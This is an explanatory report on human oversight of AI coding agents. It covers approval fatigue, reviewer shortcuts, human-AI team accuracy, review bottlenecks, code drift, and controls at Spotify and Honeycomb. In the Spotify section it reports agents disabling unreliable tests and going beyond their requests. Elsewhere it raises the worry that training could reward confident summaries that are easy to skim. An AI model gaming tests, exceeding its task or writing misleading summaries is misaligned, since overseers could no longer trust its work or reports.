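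Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but the experiment suggests that many people would approve the dangerous ones too. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which run directly on the computer.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. In his commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that this kind of fatigue is real and that the automatic check is better than constant requests. But he notes that the check still misses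 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection against deliberate attacks.

Permission requests also reduce output. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automatic check submit about 25% more sets of code changes. Those customers chose to turn it on, so they may already have differed from other customers in ways that explain some of the gap. But if permission requests stop only one in seven dangerous commands, they may not justify even a modest delay.

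### What experienced users do instead

Developers have moved away from approving or watching every step an agent takes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them from a single technology company. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed the results, but rarely watched it work. Most gave it small tasks, which made watching seem unnecessary.

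They also took shortcuts when reviewing. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the output for anything odd. When they didn't know a programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent. One developer became more confident when two agents gave similar answers, although different models often make the same errors.

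Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as practical adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. But the second shortcut can miss defects, since every silent defect in Dissanayake's experiment passed the supplied checks. Some developers adjusted their effort to the risk. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

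Usage data show a similar change as people gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

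Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent actively and step in when it matters. Some may, but a user who no longer approves each step has to interrupt to change anything, so interruptions could rise even if she paid less attention. Corrections and missing technical context accounted for 32% of interruptions, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody knows how many errors these users missed, so we can't tell from the data whether they caught a larger or smaller share.

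### Whether people and AI do better together

An overseer can also make an AI's work worse by overruling it when it was right. Studies that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together count both this mistake and the failure to catch the AI's errors.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tests could be compared. Human-AI pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone.

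The type of task mattered. The pair did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when choosing between set options, but better by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. With only 34 results for creative tasks, that gain could have been due to chance.

The result also depended on whether the human or the AI was better at the task. When humans alone beat the AI, the pair outperformed the humans by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the pair 69%. When the same researchers used the same design to test bird identification, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more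 than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice, which is how many organisations arrange oversight.

Most of that AI was older than today's generative models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall shortfall disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI pairs again beat humans alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would outscore about 70% of people working alone. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, pairs scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better partner working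 alone.

The newer review found better results where people and AI divided the work, such as by handling different subtasks. The earlier review had included only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. Human-AI pairs also gained more over humans alone when the AI explained its answers, which the earlier review had not found. These are correlations across very different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues say controlled tests are still needed. They checked the AI agents' reading of only 30 papers at each stage.

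Giving a person the final say can therefore lower accuracy when the AI is the better judge. An organisation might still want the person there, because the reviews count a trivial wrong answer the same as a disastrous one. Someone who spoils several easy answers but stops one ruinous payment would count as a failure in the reviews but be worth the cost to the company. This argument holds only if people do catch the ruinous errors, and the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, which gives little reason to assume they do.

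### The worry about lost skill

Tired reviewers can recover after a break, but people who hand work to an AI may slowly lose the ability to judge that work. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and stops drafting her own. She may gradually get worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

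In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers often train AI on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken later reviews further.

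There is better evidence that skill helps people catch errors than that oversight erodes skill. In Dissanayake's experiment, stronger programmers caught more defects. One person interviewed in an earlier part of that project felt that their coding was "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything. But the experiment found no link between experience with agents and the share of defects caught. If skill faded quickly, heavy users should have done worse. With 36 people and a single session, the experiment could easily have missed a slow decline. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but this doesn't show that those people would miss more errors. To find out whether oversight erodes skill, researchers would need to follow the same overseers for months or years and test them without the AI.

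One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page to assess, while a person using an agent has to authorise actions within a long plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Both replies are plausible, but participants in Dissanayake's experiment improved within a single session. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had performed. They checked about as often as before, but more of their tests were relevant and they interpreted the results better.

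### Ways to raise the catch rate

That improvement offers some support for Yin and colleagues' idea of planting known errors, at least if reviewers learn which ones they missed. The experiment had no group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. Feedback barely changed reviewers' confidence, so employers would do better to rely on the measured catch rate than on how sure a reviewer feels. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when someone needs a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge employees' performance.

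Employers can also limit how much each person reviews. Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, shifts and fewer requests for approval, with related actions grouped into one review. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment gives a reason to try this, although Anthropic doesn't report whether a break restores the higher rate. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they may think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. They may also reject plans because they prefer another approach. Reviewing a plan won't catch an agent that later departs from it. Reviewing a batch of completed actions is safe only if someone can still reverse them.

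Mitchell and colleagues and the World Economic Forum article both recommend regular practice without AI to preserve skill, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. The employer gives up some of the time the AI saves in return for better judgement later. Nobody has yet measured how much practice is enough.

A visible failure can make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one correct task in between. Just six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already met a visible one.

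A tool may therefore help more by exposing a specific error than by reminding people that errors happen. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that tools show which requirements the automatic checks have not covered. One participant found a defect by noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capitalization. But such signals may mislead people if they rely on the agent's own claims. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. They suspect that the ticks helped make people more confident in wrong answers.

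## Does reviewing AI-written software cancel the time it saves?

Reviewing AI-written code seems to use up a good part of the time that AI saves, but probably not all of it. During 2026, software teams started many more changes but finished only somewhat more. Nobody has measured how much of that gap comes from review, and many of the available figures come from companies that sell tools to close it.

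### Why faster writing lengthens the queue

A developer usually writes a change on a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch. She then opens a pull request to ask her colleagues to accept the change into the shared version, or main branch. A colleague reads the change and may ask for corrections. Automatic tests run before and after the change joins the main branch, and the team then releases the new version to users.

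The slowest of these stages limits how much a team can release. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and has time to review 12. If an agent doubles the number written to 20, the team releases 12 a week, two more than before, and the other eight join a queue. After ten weeks, 80 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait nearly seven weeks for a reviewer. The team can then write fewer changes, review them less carefully or find a quicker way to review.

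Coding agents opened more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits, or saved sets of edits, that September, more than five times the previous year's figure. The company is rebuilding its systems to accept new code up to 35 times faster (Smith, 2026, *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*), but human review is harder to speed up.

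Developers also spend little of their week writing code. Atlassian, which sells project management software, puts the share at 16%, or 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026). An agent that wrote all the code instantly would save at most 6.4 hours, and the same amount of extra review and repair would cancel the saving. Agents can save more if they also help with other work, such as tracing a bug or explaining unfamiliar code.

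### What DORA found

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams about how they work and how well they deliver. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput (more changes delivered in less time) but also with more instability (releases that failed more often or needed more repair). Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, attributes the loss of stability to weak foundations, and DORA's researchers describe AI as an amplifier of a team's existing strengths and faults.

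Throughput counts changes that have passed review, so the survey is some evidence that review does not cancel the whole gain. But the survey relies on people's own accounts of their work, and well-run teams may have adopted AI sooner.

*The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (DORA, 2026) returns to these results. AI's largest effect was on how effective individuals felt, and its second largest was on instability. The report infers from this that developers lose less time to unstable software than they gain from being more effective. The inference is weak because the effects are measured on standardised scales, not in hours. A modest rise in instability could take more time to fix than a larger rise in effectiveness saves.

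Faros, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in July 2025 that developers using AI merge 98% more pull requests, based on records from more than 10,000 developers. People often credit this figure to DORA, whose own report came out two months later. Faros then repeated the figure in its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. Faros also found that developers completed 21% more tasks but that their organisations delivered no faster, whereas DORA's respondents reported higher throughput.

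The 2026 report deals mainly with money. DORA expects productivity to dip when a company first adopts AI, because developers need time to learn the tools, testing and approval have to adapt to more code, and people must check output that looks very much like correct code. DORA calls this checking effort the "verification tax". Its 2025 survey did not find that AI reduced friction at work, and DORA suggests that the effort people save on writing routine code often goes into checking instead.

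The report includes a calculation for a hypothetical company with 500 technical staff who each cost $176,000 a year. Tools and training cost about $5.1 million, and a 15% dip in productivity over three months costs another $3.3 million. AI brings in $11.6 million, mostly in developers' time, so the first-year return is 39% and the investment pays for itself in about eight months. DORA tells readers to replace its assumptions with their own.

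The calculation includes some checking in the three-month dip but leaves out the cost of extra review after that. If this review took each employee an extra 1.5 hours a week over the year, the return would fall to about zero. DORA also suggests a cautious scenario in which benefits are 20% lower and costs 50% higher, partly because of slow code review. In the same example, those changes would turn the 39% gain into a loss of about 26%.

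### Industry figures from 2026

CircleCI sells a service that runs automatic tests on new code, so its records show where changes slow down. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) compares the records for September 2025 with those from a year earlier. At the median team, test runs on feature branches rose 15%, while runs on the main branch fell 7%. Only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest share in more than five years. The busiest 5% of teams did better, with 85% more runs on feature branches and 26% more on the main branch.

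By August 2026, the testing problems had eased. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from CircleCI's newsletter, drew on 22 million runs from that month and found that main-branch success rates had recovered and teams were fixing failures sooner. But since the first quarter, activity had grown 40% on feature branches and only 17% on the main branch. The median main-branch process still ran about 1.7 times a day, almost the same as in the previous quarter.

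If teams are better at testing and repairing code but still finish little more of it, human review is an obvious possible cause. However, CircleCI's records don't show how long changes waited for review. Confident Commit suggests another possibility, that teams are using their extra capacity to start more work. It illustrates the effect with Little's Law, under which the average time to finish a job in a stable system equals the number of jobs in progress divided by the number finished per week. A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week takes an average of two weeks to finish each one. If AI lets the team keep 40 in progress but it still finishes 10 a week, the average rises to four weeks. The team could then shorten the wait by starting less work.

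The records are also an imperfect measure of output. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that CircleCI counts test runs, not releases or features. An agent that fails a test and tries again four times adds five runs to a feature branch but only one change. Developers also abandon some branches on purpose, because AI has made it easy to try an idea. Both would widen the gap between feature branches and the main branch even if nobody waited for a review.

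In a survey by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, teams using AI similarly complained that the volume of generated changes slowed their reviews and made reliability hard to judge (Pogorelec, *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, 2026). Almost half the organisations (48.8%) used AI for some task connected with testing and release, but only 8% ran AI steps directly within a build or test. Most could therefore automate more of the checking, although an AI checker may overlook the same problems as the AI that wrote the code.

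Atlassian reported the sharpest change. Its survey of 3,500 developers and managers (2025) found that 68% of developers saved more than ten hours a week with AI. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that a year later, only 26% reported saving ten or more, and only 28% noticed less friction than before they had AI. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) adds that 87% of the professionals surveyed still thought AI helped them write and deliver code faster, while 65% of developers reported extra work reviewing it.

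Review probably explains some of this fall, but the survey can't show how much. The 2026 sample was different and smaller, with just over 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders. People who have used AI for two years may also have forgotten how long tasks took without it. And if managers assign new projects to fill the hours AI frees, developers may produce more without feeling they have saved time.

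### Trials with and without AI

Randomly assigning tasks avoids some of these problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result became famous, but developers have long since replaced the tools it tested.

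METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers also worked on other things while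 an agent worked, which made their time hard to record.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and estimates speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. One of its estimates, 20%, rests on assumptions chosen to favour AI.

Both trials counted the time developers spent on their own tasks, including checking what the AI gave them. They did not count the time of colleagues who reviewed the finished change, or of anyone who repaired it months later. A developer could therefore finish 18% sooner while her team lost time overall, if her colleagues' extra time on the review exceeded the time she saved.

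People's own estimates are far more optimistic. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Looking back, they estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people, and value isn't the same as speed, but the contrast is a good reason to discount self-reports. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

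### Outside approval and peer review

An organisation with too much to review can change who does the reviewing. DORA compared two arrangements in its 2019 survey, before coding agents existed. Some organisations required approval from outside the team, typically from a senior manager or a change advisory board. Others relied on peer review, in which a colleague reads each change during development, and on automatic tests to catch faults early.

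DORA found that outside approval slowed delivery, and found no evidence that organisations with more formal outside review had fewer failed changes. Peer review supported by automatic tests did better. Peer review can also satisfy regulators who require that nobody approves their own work, because a second person still reviews the change. Organisations that kept a formal process performed better when their staff clearly understood how to get a change approved.

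One reason is that a distant committee may not understand what a change will do. Another is that when approval takes weeks, a team saves up its changes and releases them together. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a month, each with a 2% chance of containing a fault. If it releases them one at a time, it can tell which change caused a failure and withdraw only that one. If it releases all 20 together, the chance that the release contains at least one fault is about 33%. If the release fails, the team has to search 20 changes for the cause, and withdrawing the release also takes the other 19 away from users. If a manager responds to the failure by adding another approval, the next batch will be even larger.

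The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the finding. Releasing changes in a monthly batch instead of singly leaves the average number of faults at 0.4 a month, but raises the share of releases that fail from 2% to 33%. If a committee caught half the faults, users would meet half as many, but about 18% of the monthly releases would still fail, nine times the rate for single changes. If respondents counted each release as one change, a committee that prevented many faults could therefore look useless or even harmful. Large batches would still make each failure slower to diagnose, which remains a reason to prefer small releases.

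The survey also can't show that outside approval caused the slower delivery. Organisations with fragile systems, or in closely regulated industries, have more reason to set up a committee. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after things go wrong, which alone could produce a link between committees and failures.

Coding agents make the comparison harder to apply today. In 2019, a person had written each change and could usually explain it to the reviewer. Now the developer may be reading the code for the first time too, and her colleagues have many more changes to review. Automatic tests help with the volume but miss some important faults, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often miss those faults too. Peer review may still work better than review by a committee, which would have just as many changes to review and know less about the code. But peer review may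 not work as well as it did in 2019.

Some of DORA's advice depends less on who wrote the code. It recommends identifying risky changes early and reviewing them more closely, because putting every change through the same process leaves reviewers too little time for the risky ones. The freight company that checked only its riskiest declarations benefited for the same reason. A team could accept a spelling correction if it passes the tests, and have two people read any change to its payment system.

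### How often people step in at AI companies

Staff at AI companies, which have as much experience as anyone with letting agents write software, still take part in most of the work. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure measures how often people were involved, not how long they spent, so a developer who corrects one line counts the same as one who rewrites the whole change.

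In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, working alone, completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

Someone still has to check which attempts succeeded. Suppose a researcher gives the agents 100 tasks that would each take her three hours, and that failed attempts are worthless. At a 46% success rate, the agents save her 138 hours of work. If she needs half an hour to check each result, she spends 50 hours checking and still saves 88. If she needs an hour and a half, she spends 150 hours checking and loses 12 overall. Checking cancels the saving once it takes about 83 minutes per task. At March's success rate, the limit would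 have been about 41 minutes.

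## Can written rules and automatic tests limit drift without slowing work?

Reviewers usually look at one change at a time, so they can miss damage that builds up over hundreds of changes. Written rules for the AI and automatic tests can cover every change while taking little human time. In the best comparison so far, software projects with written rules lost less quality after adopting coding agents than projects without such rules, and they showed no clear loss of speed. It is less certain that the rules caused the difference, because teams that write them may be more careful anyway.

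### How drift builds up in code

An AI's work drifts when it gradually departs from the standards or aims that people set for it. This can happen in code even if every change works. Suppose a program has a function that calculates delivery dates, but an agent writes a new one instead of using it. The tests pass and the reviewer sees nothing wrong. After 20 such changes, the program has 21 functions that do the same job. When the company stops delivering on Sundays, somebody has to find and correct all of them.

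Researchers measure drift with programs that examine code without running it. One, SonarQube, counts warnings about reliability, security and maintenance problems, measures the share of duplicated lines, and scores complexity, or how hard the code is for a person to follow. These measures are indirect because some warnings are false alarms and complex code can still be correct.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) covers 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers compared each project before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months in similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. Commits rose 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, with no significant gain after that. Warnings rose by an average of 30% and complexity by 42%,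 and these increases lasted.

Much of the drift came from having more code. After He and colleagues adjusted for project size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%.

Complex code slows later work because developers must understand it before they can safely change it. He and colleagues write that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines of code added the next month by 64.5%, but their published coefficient implies a cut of about 39%. By that coefficient, a 42% rise in complexity would cut output by about 22%. That is too little to explain why the early gain vanished, since complexity would have to roughly quadruple to cancel Cursor's boost. He and colleagues suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

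*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used the same method to study agents that open pull requests on their own. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI coding tools, commits rose 36%. In 117 projects that already used such tools, commits rose only 3%, which could be due to chance. Complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%. Warnings rose by 18% and 19%, although the second figure could also be due to chance.

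Teams that already had AI help therefore seem to have ended up with the extra complexity but hardly any extra speed. The evidence for that group is weaker, because it had only 73 comparison projects and its complexity was already unusually high two months before it started using agents.

### What a few pages of instructions may do

These averages combine teams that gave their agents detailed instructions with teams that gave them none. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, separated the two. They sorted projects into four levels according to the AI instructions that developers had saved alongside the code:

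- **Level 1:** no instructions, so the agent starts each session knowing nothing about the project.
- **Level 2:** background and rules, such as coding standards, a description of the system's design, or an order never to use unexplained numbers.
- **Level 3:** reusable abilities, such as a named agent with a set role, a packaged command, or a guide to changing the database.
- **Level 4:** workflows that coordinate several agents and specify how one passes work to the next.

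A project's level is the highest one at which it has at least one file. The researchers wrote software to assign the levels, and its levels matched human judges' levels on 34 of 35 projects. They developed the software on 441 private projects from 27 companies. Two-thirds of those projects had no instructions, and none had reached level 4. Developers had never edited 74% of the instruction files after first saving them.

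To see whether instructions made a difference, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues examined the open-source projects that Agarwal had studied. Their main comparison covered 396 projects in which an agent was the first AI tool. Of these, 214 had no instructions and 182 had some, usually at level 2. They estimated how each group changed after adopting agents, compared with similar projects without agents.

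| Change after adopting agents | No instructions | Some instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines of code added | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose about half as much in projects with instructions as in those without them. If He's coefficient applies to these projects, a 53% rise would cut later output by about 26%, and a 27% rise by about 16%. Writing a few pages of instructions would then take little effort compared with the output it saves, even though a good deal of drift would remain.

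However, the gap between the groups is statistically uncertain. Complexity ended up about 21% higher without instructions than with them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% lower to 59% higher, based on the published standard errors and assuming the two estimates are independent. As for speed, commits ended up about 7% lower with instructions, with an interval from 24% lower to 13% higher, while lines added ended up higher. The data show no clear loss of speed, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

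The two groups also differed before they adopted agents. Across all the projects the researchers classified, the median project with instructions had 389 pull requests, compared with 87 for the median project without them. Busier projects may test more thoroughly and review more strictly. They may also use better models, which the researchers couldn't observe. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call their results "hypothesis-generating" for these reasons.

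In the main comparison, under 4% of the projects with instructions had saved any before the month their agents arrived, which makes the results harder to interpret. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that some teams may have written instructions because agents had already damaged their code, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit. But a careful team might have controlled quality through strict review from the start and written its instructions later, so some of the apparent benefit could come from the review.

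Earlier results from He and colleagues give another reason for caution. They identified Cursor users by their saved configuration files, so nearly all of those projects would count as having instructions. Complexity still rose 42%, closer to the 53% for projects without instructions than to the 27% for projects with them. It rose even more in projects that kept editing their Cursor rules, probably because they used the tool more. Cursor and its models were less capable then, so the difference could reflect better technology. It could also mean that some instructions do little. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues recorded only whether instructions existed, so an empty template counted the same as a carefully maintained guide.

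More elaborate instructions did not help with everything. When the researchers included projects that had used AI tools before, complexity rose 54% at level 1 and 40% at level 2, with no detectable rise at levels 3 and 4. But the share of duplicated lines rose 31% at level 4. These projects may use agents most heavily, and agents working separately may write the same code twice. Only 23 projects were at level 3 and 40 at level 4, so the results for both complexity and duplication at these levels are uncertain.

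Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that gives written instructions to a random half of similar projects before agents start work on them. Even without that experiment, a team has good reason to write a few pages of instructions, because doing so takes so little effort.

### Automatic checks at Spotify

An agent can ignore a written rule, but it can't open a pull request that a program blocks. Spotify built its background coding agent around such blocks. The agent grew out of Fleet Management, which Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes as a way to make the same change across thousands of software components. Fleet Management originally relied on scripts, but these became unwieldy when a change had many special cases, so Spotify added an AI agent to write the harder changes.

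Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes three ways the agent can fail. It may produce no pull request, a minor annoyance because an engineer can make the change by hand. It may produce one that fails the tests, leaving an engineer to decide whether to rescue half-broken code. Or it may produce one that passes the tests but does the wrong thing. Spotify considers this the most serious failure because reviewers struggle to spot it among thousands of changes. Participants in Dissanayake's experiment often missed silent defects of this kind.

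Spotify first limits the agent to an isolated environment where it can read the relevant code, edit files and run checks, but has almost no access to other systems. Separate software sends the finished code to the shared site and handles messages to staff.

The agent can request a check at any point. Spotify's software selects checks based on the files in the component, and these format the code, build the program and run its tests. If a check fails, the software returns only the most relevant error messages, and the agent tries again without having to search through pages of output.

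Once these checks have passed, a second language model, the judge, compares the change with the original request and can veto it. Spotify added the judge because agents sometimes did more than engineers had asked, such as reorganising code or switching off unreliable tests. Tests alone don't catch an agent that switches off a test, because it can pass the remaining ones without fixing anything. Before opening a pull request, the software runs all the relevant checks again. If any fails, it doesn't open the pull request and shows the user an error message.

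Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter of the changes, and the agent corrected half of those. The other half, about one in eight of all changes, would never reach a reviewer, which could save reviewers a lot of time. But as of December 2025, Spotify had not tested the judge's accuracy, so nobody knew how many vetoes were mistaken or how many bad changes got through.

Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes a summary of a Spotify interview, according to which the judge raised the success rate of pull requests from about 25% to 80%. The veto figures can't account for this increase. Suppose 50 of 200 changes would have succeeded without the judge. If the judge stopped 50 bad changes and the agent fixed 25 of them, 175 pull requests would be opened and 75 of those, or 43%, would be good. The figures may come from different periods, or other improvements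 may have caused much of the increase.

Spotify also turns its written standards into automatic checks. According to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, the company recommends certain technologies and designs for each type of component. If an agent uses a design that Spotify discourages, a program flags it immediately and the agent corrects it. Agents do measurably worse in Spotify's less consistent code, so limiting drift may also help them do better work later.

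These checks have not prevented a large rise in output. Spotify reports 76% more pull requests, and says that one engineer can now make a change in a few days that used to take hundreds of teams weeks or months. It doesn't say how much faster the agent would be without the checks. The checks use computing time and cause some retries, but they also spare engineers from repairing broken code, which Spotify found the agent often produced without them.

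### What got past the checks

Spotify reviewed its quality controls because its monthly merged changes had more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, by Singer, the company's head of technology and platforms, describes the results. That year, an automatic upgrade had passed every check and then failed in live use, affecting customers. Spotify responded by strengthening its safeguards and its ability to reverse changes. It also began scheduling automatic changes for the responsible team's working hours, so that someone would be there if one failed.

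The mobile app had a problem closer to drift. Each release could look healthy while small faults accumulated. Singer describes a cycle that began long before AI. Spotify ships features quickly, quality slips in ways it doesn't measure, and it adds new measures and recovers. Then quality slips somewhere else. Faster development shortens the cycle, so the company has to find gaps in its measurements sooner. A test that compares each release only with the previous one can miss this decline. If every release makes an app start 1% more slowly and the alarm sounds at 5%, the app will take about 22% longer to start after 20 releases, with no alarm.

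Some faults arose when ordinary problems combined, and Singer does not blame poor AI code. On 24 June, video podcasts that normally appeared within minutes took hours, because a scheduled job was competing with new episodes, a quality improvement had increased the computing power each episode needed, and a bug had cut processing capacity by about 10%. Spotify has since added monitoring of the whole process and given new uploads priority.

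Outages disrupted Gergely's podcast on Spotify three times in five weeks, and he reported the June fault before Spotify's alarms went off. He stopped publishing video there and accused the company of putting AI ahead of reliability. His experience shows that the checks didn't protect every customer, but it doesn't show that AI caused the outages or made them more common. Spotify's review doesn't give the number of incidents before and after its output doubled, so there is no way to tell whether its changes have become riskier.

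### More changes and more incidents at Honeycomb

Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Its incidents rose from an average of 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second.

If Honeycomb made 2.5 times as many changes in both quarters, incidents per change were about 31% below the old level in the first quarter and 15% above it in the second. Honeycomb concludes that incidents have grown roughly in proportion to changes. The estimate is crude because it relies on merges from the busiest days, and the company also hired engineers and reorganised its work in this period.

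Honeycomb's failures grew in proportion to its changes, so each change is about as risky as before, and oversight seems to have kept pace with output. But the company still has nearly three times as many failures to deal with, and it acknowledges that this has strained its teams. Whether productive use has risen depends on the value of the extra changes. The company has gained a lot if they are as valuable as the old ones, but if they are mostly minor features, the harm from the extra incidents could outweigh their benefits. Honeycomb calls merges an input, not a result, and hasn't measured their value.

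Honeycomb relies heavily on limiting damage after release. The company's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* describes hourly releases that together carry about 70 pull requests a day. Staff withdraw one to three of those changes on a typical day. Because releases are so frequent, a bad change usually affects users for less than an hour. Engineers also put risky features behind switches, so they can turn one off without reversing the rest of the release.

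Honeycomb also halved the duration of its automatic test runs in March 2026, and the number of runs a day roughly doubled. A 15-minute test adds a quarter to the total time for a change that takes an hour to write, but it quadruples the total for a change that an agent writes in five minutes. Slow tests can therefore cancel much of an agent's speed even when no one is waiting for human review.

Unlike most of the companies in Denisov-Blanch's sample, Honeycomb keeps revising its instructions. When an error gets past both the developer and the reviewer, staff add a rule to the agent's instructions or to the software that reviews code. This should stop some errors from recurring, but Honeycomb hasn't published how often the errors its rules cover occurred before and after the rules were added.

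Honeycomb reports that Intercom, a customer service software company whose methods it followed, doubled its releases while downtime from faulty changes fell 35%. Intercom invested heavily in shared instructions for its AI agents before it let software approve some changes. Intercom withdrew 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones, but AI may have handled the easier work.

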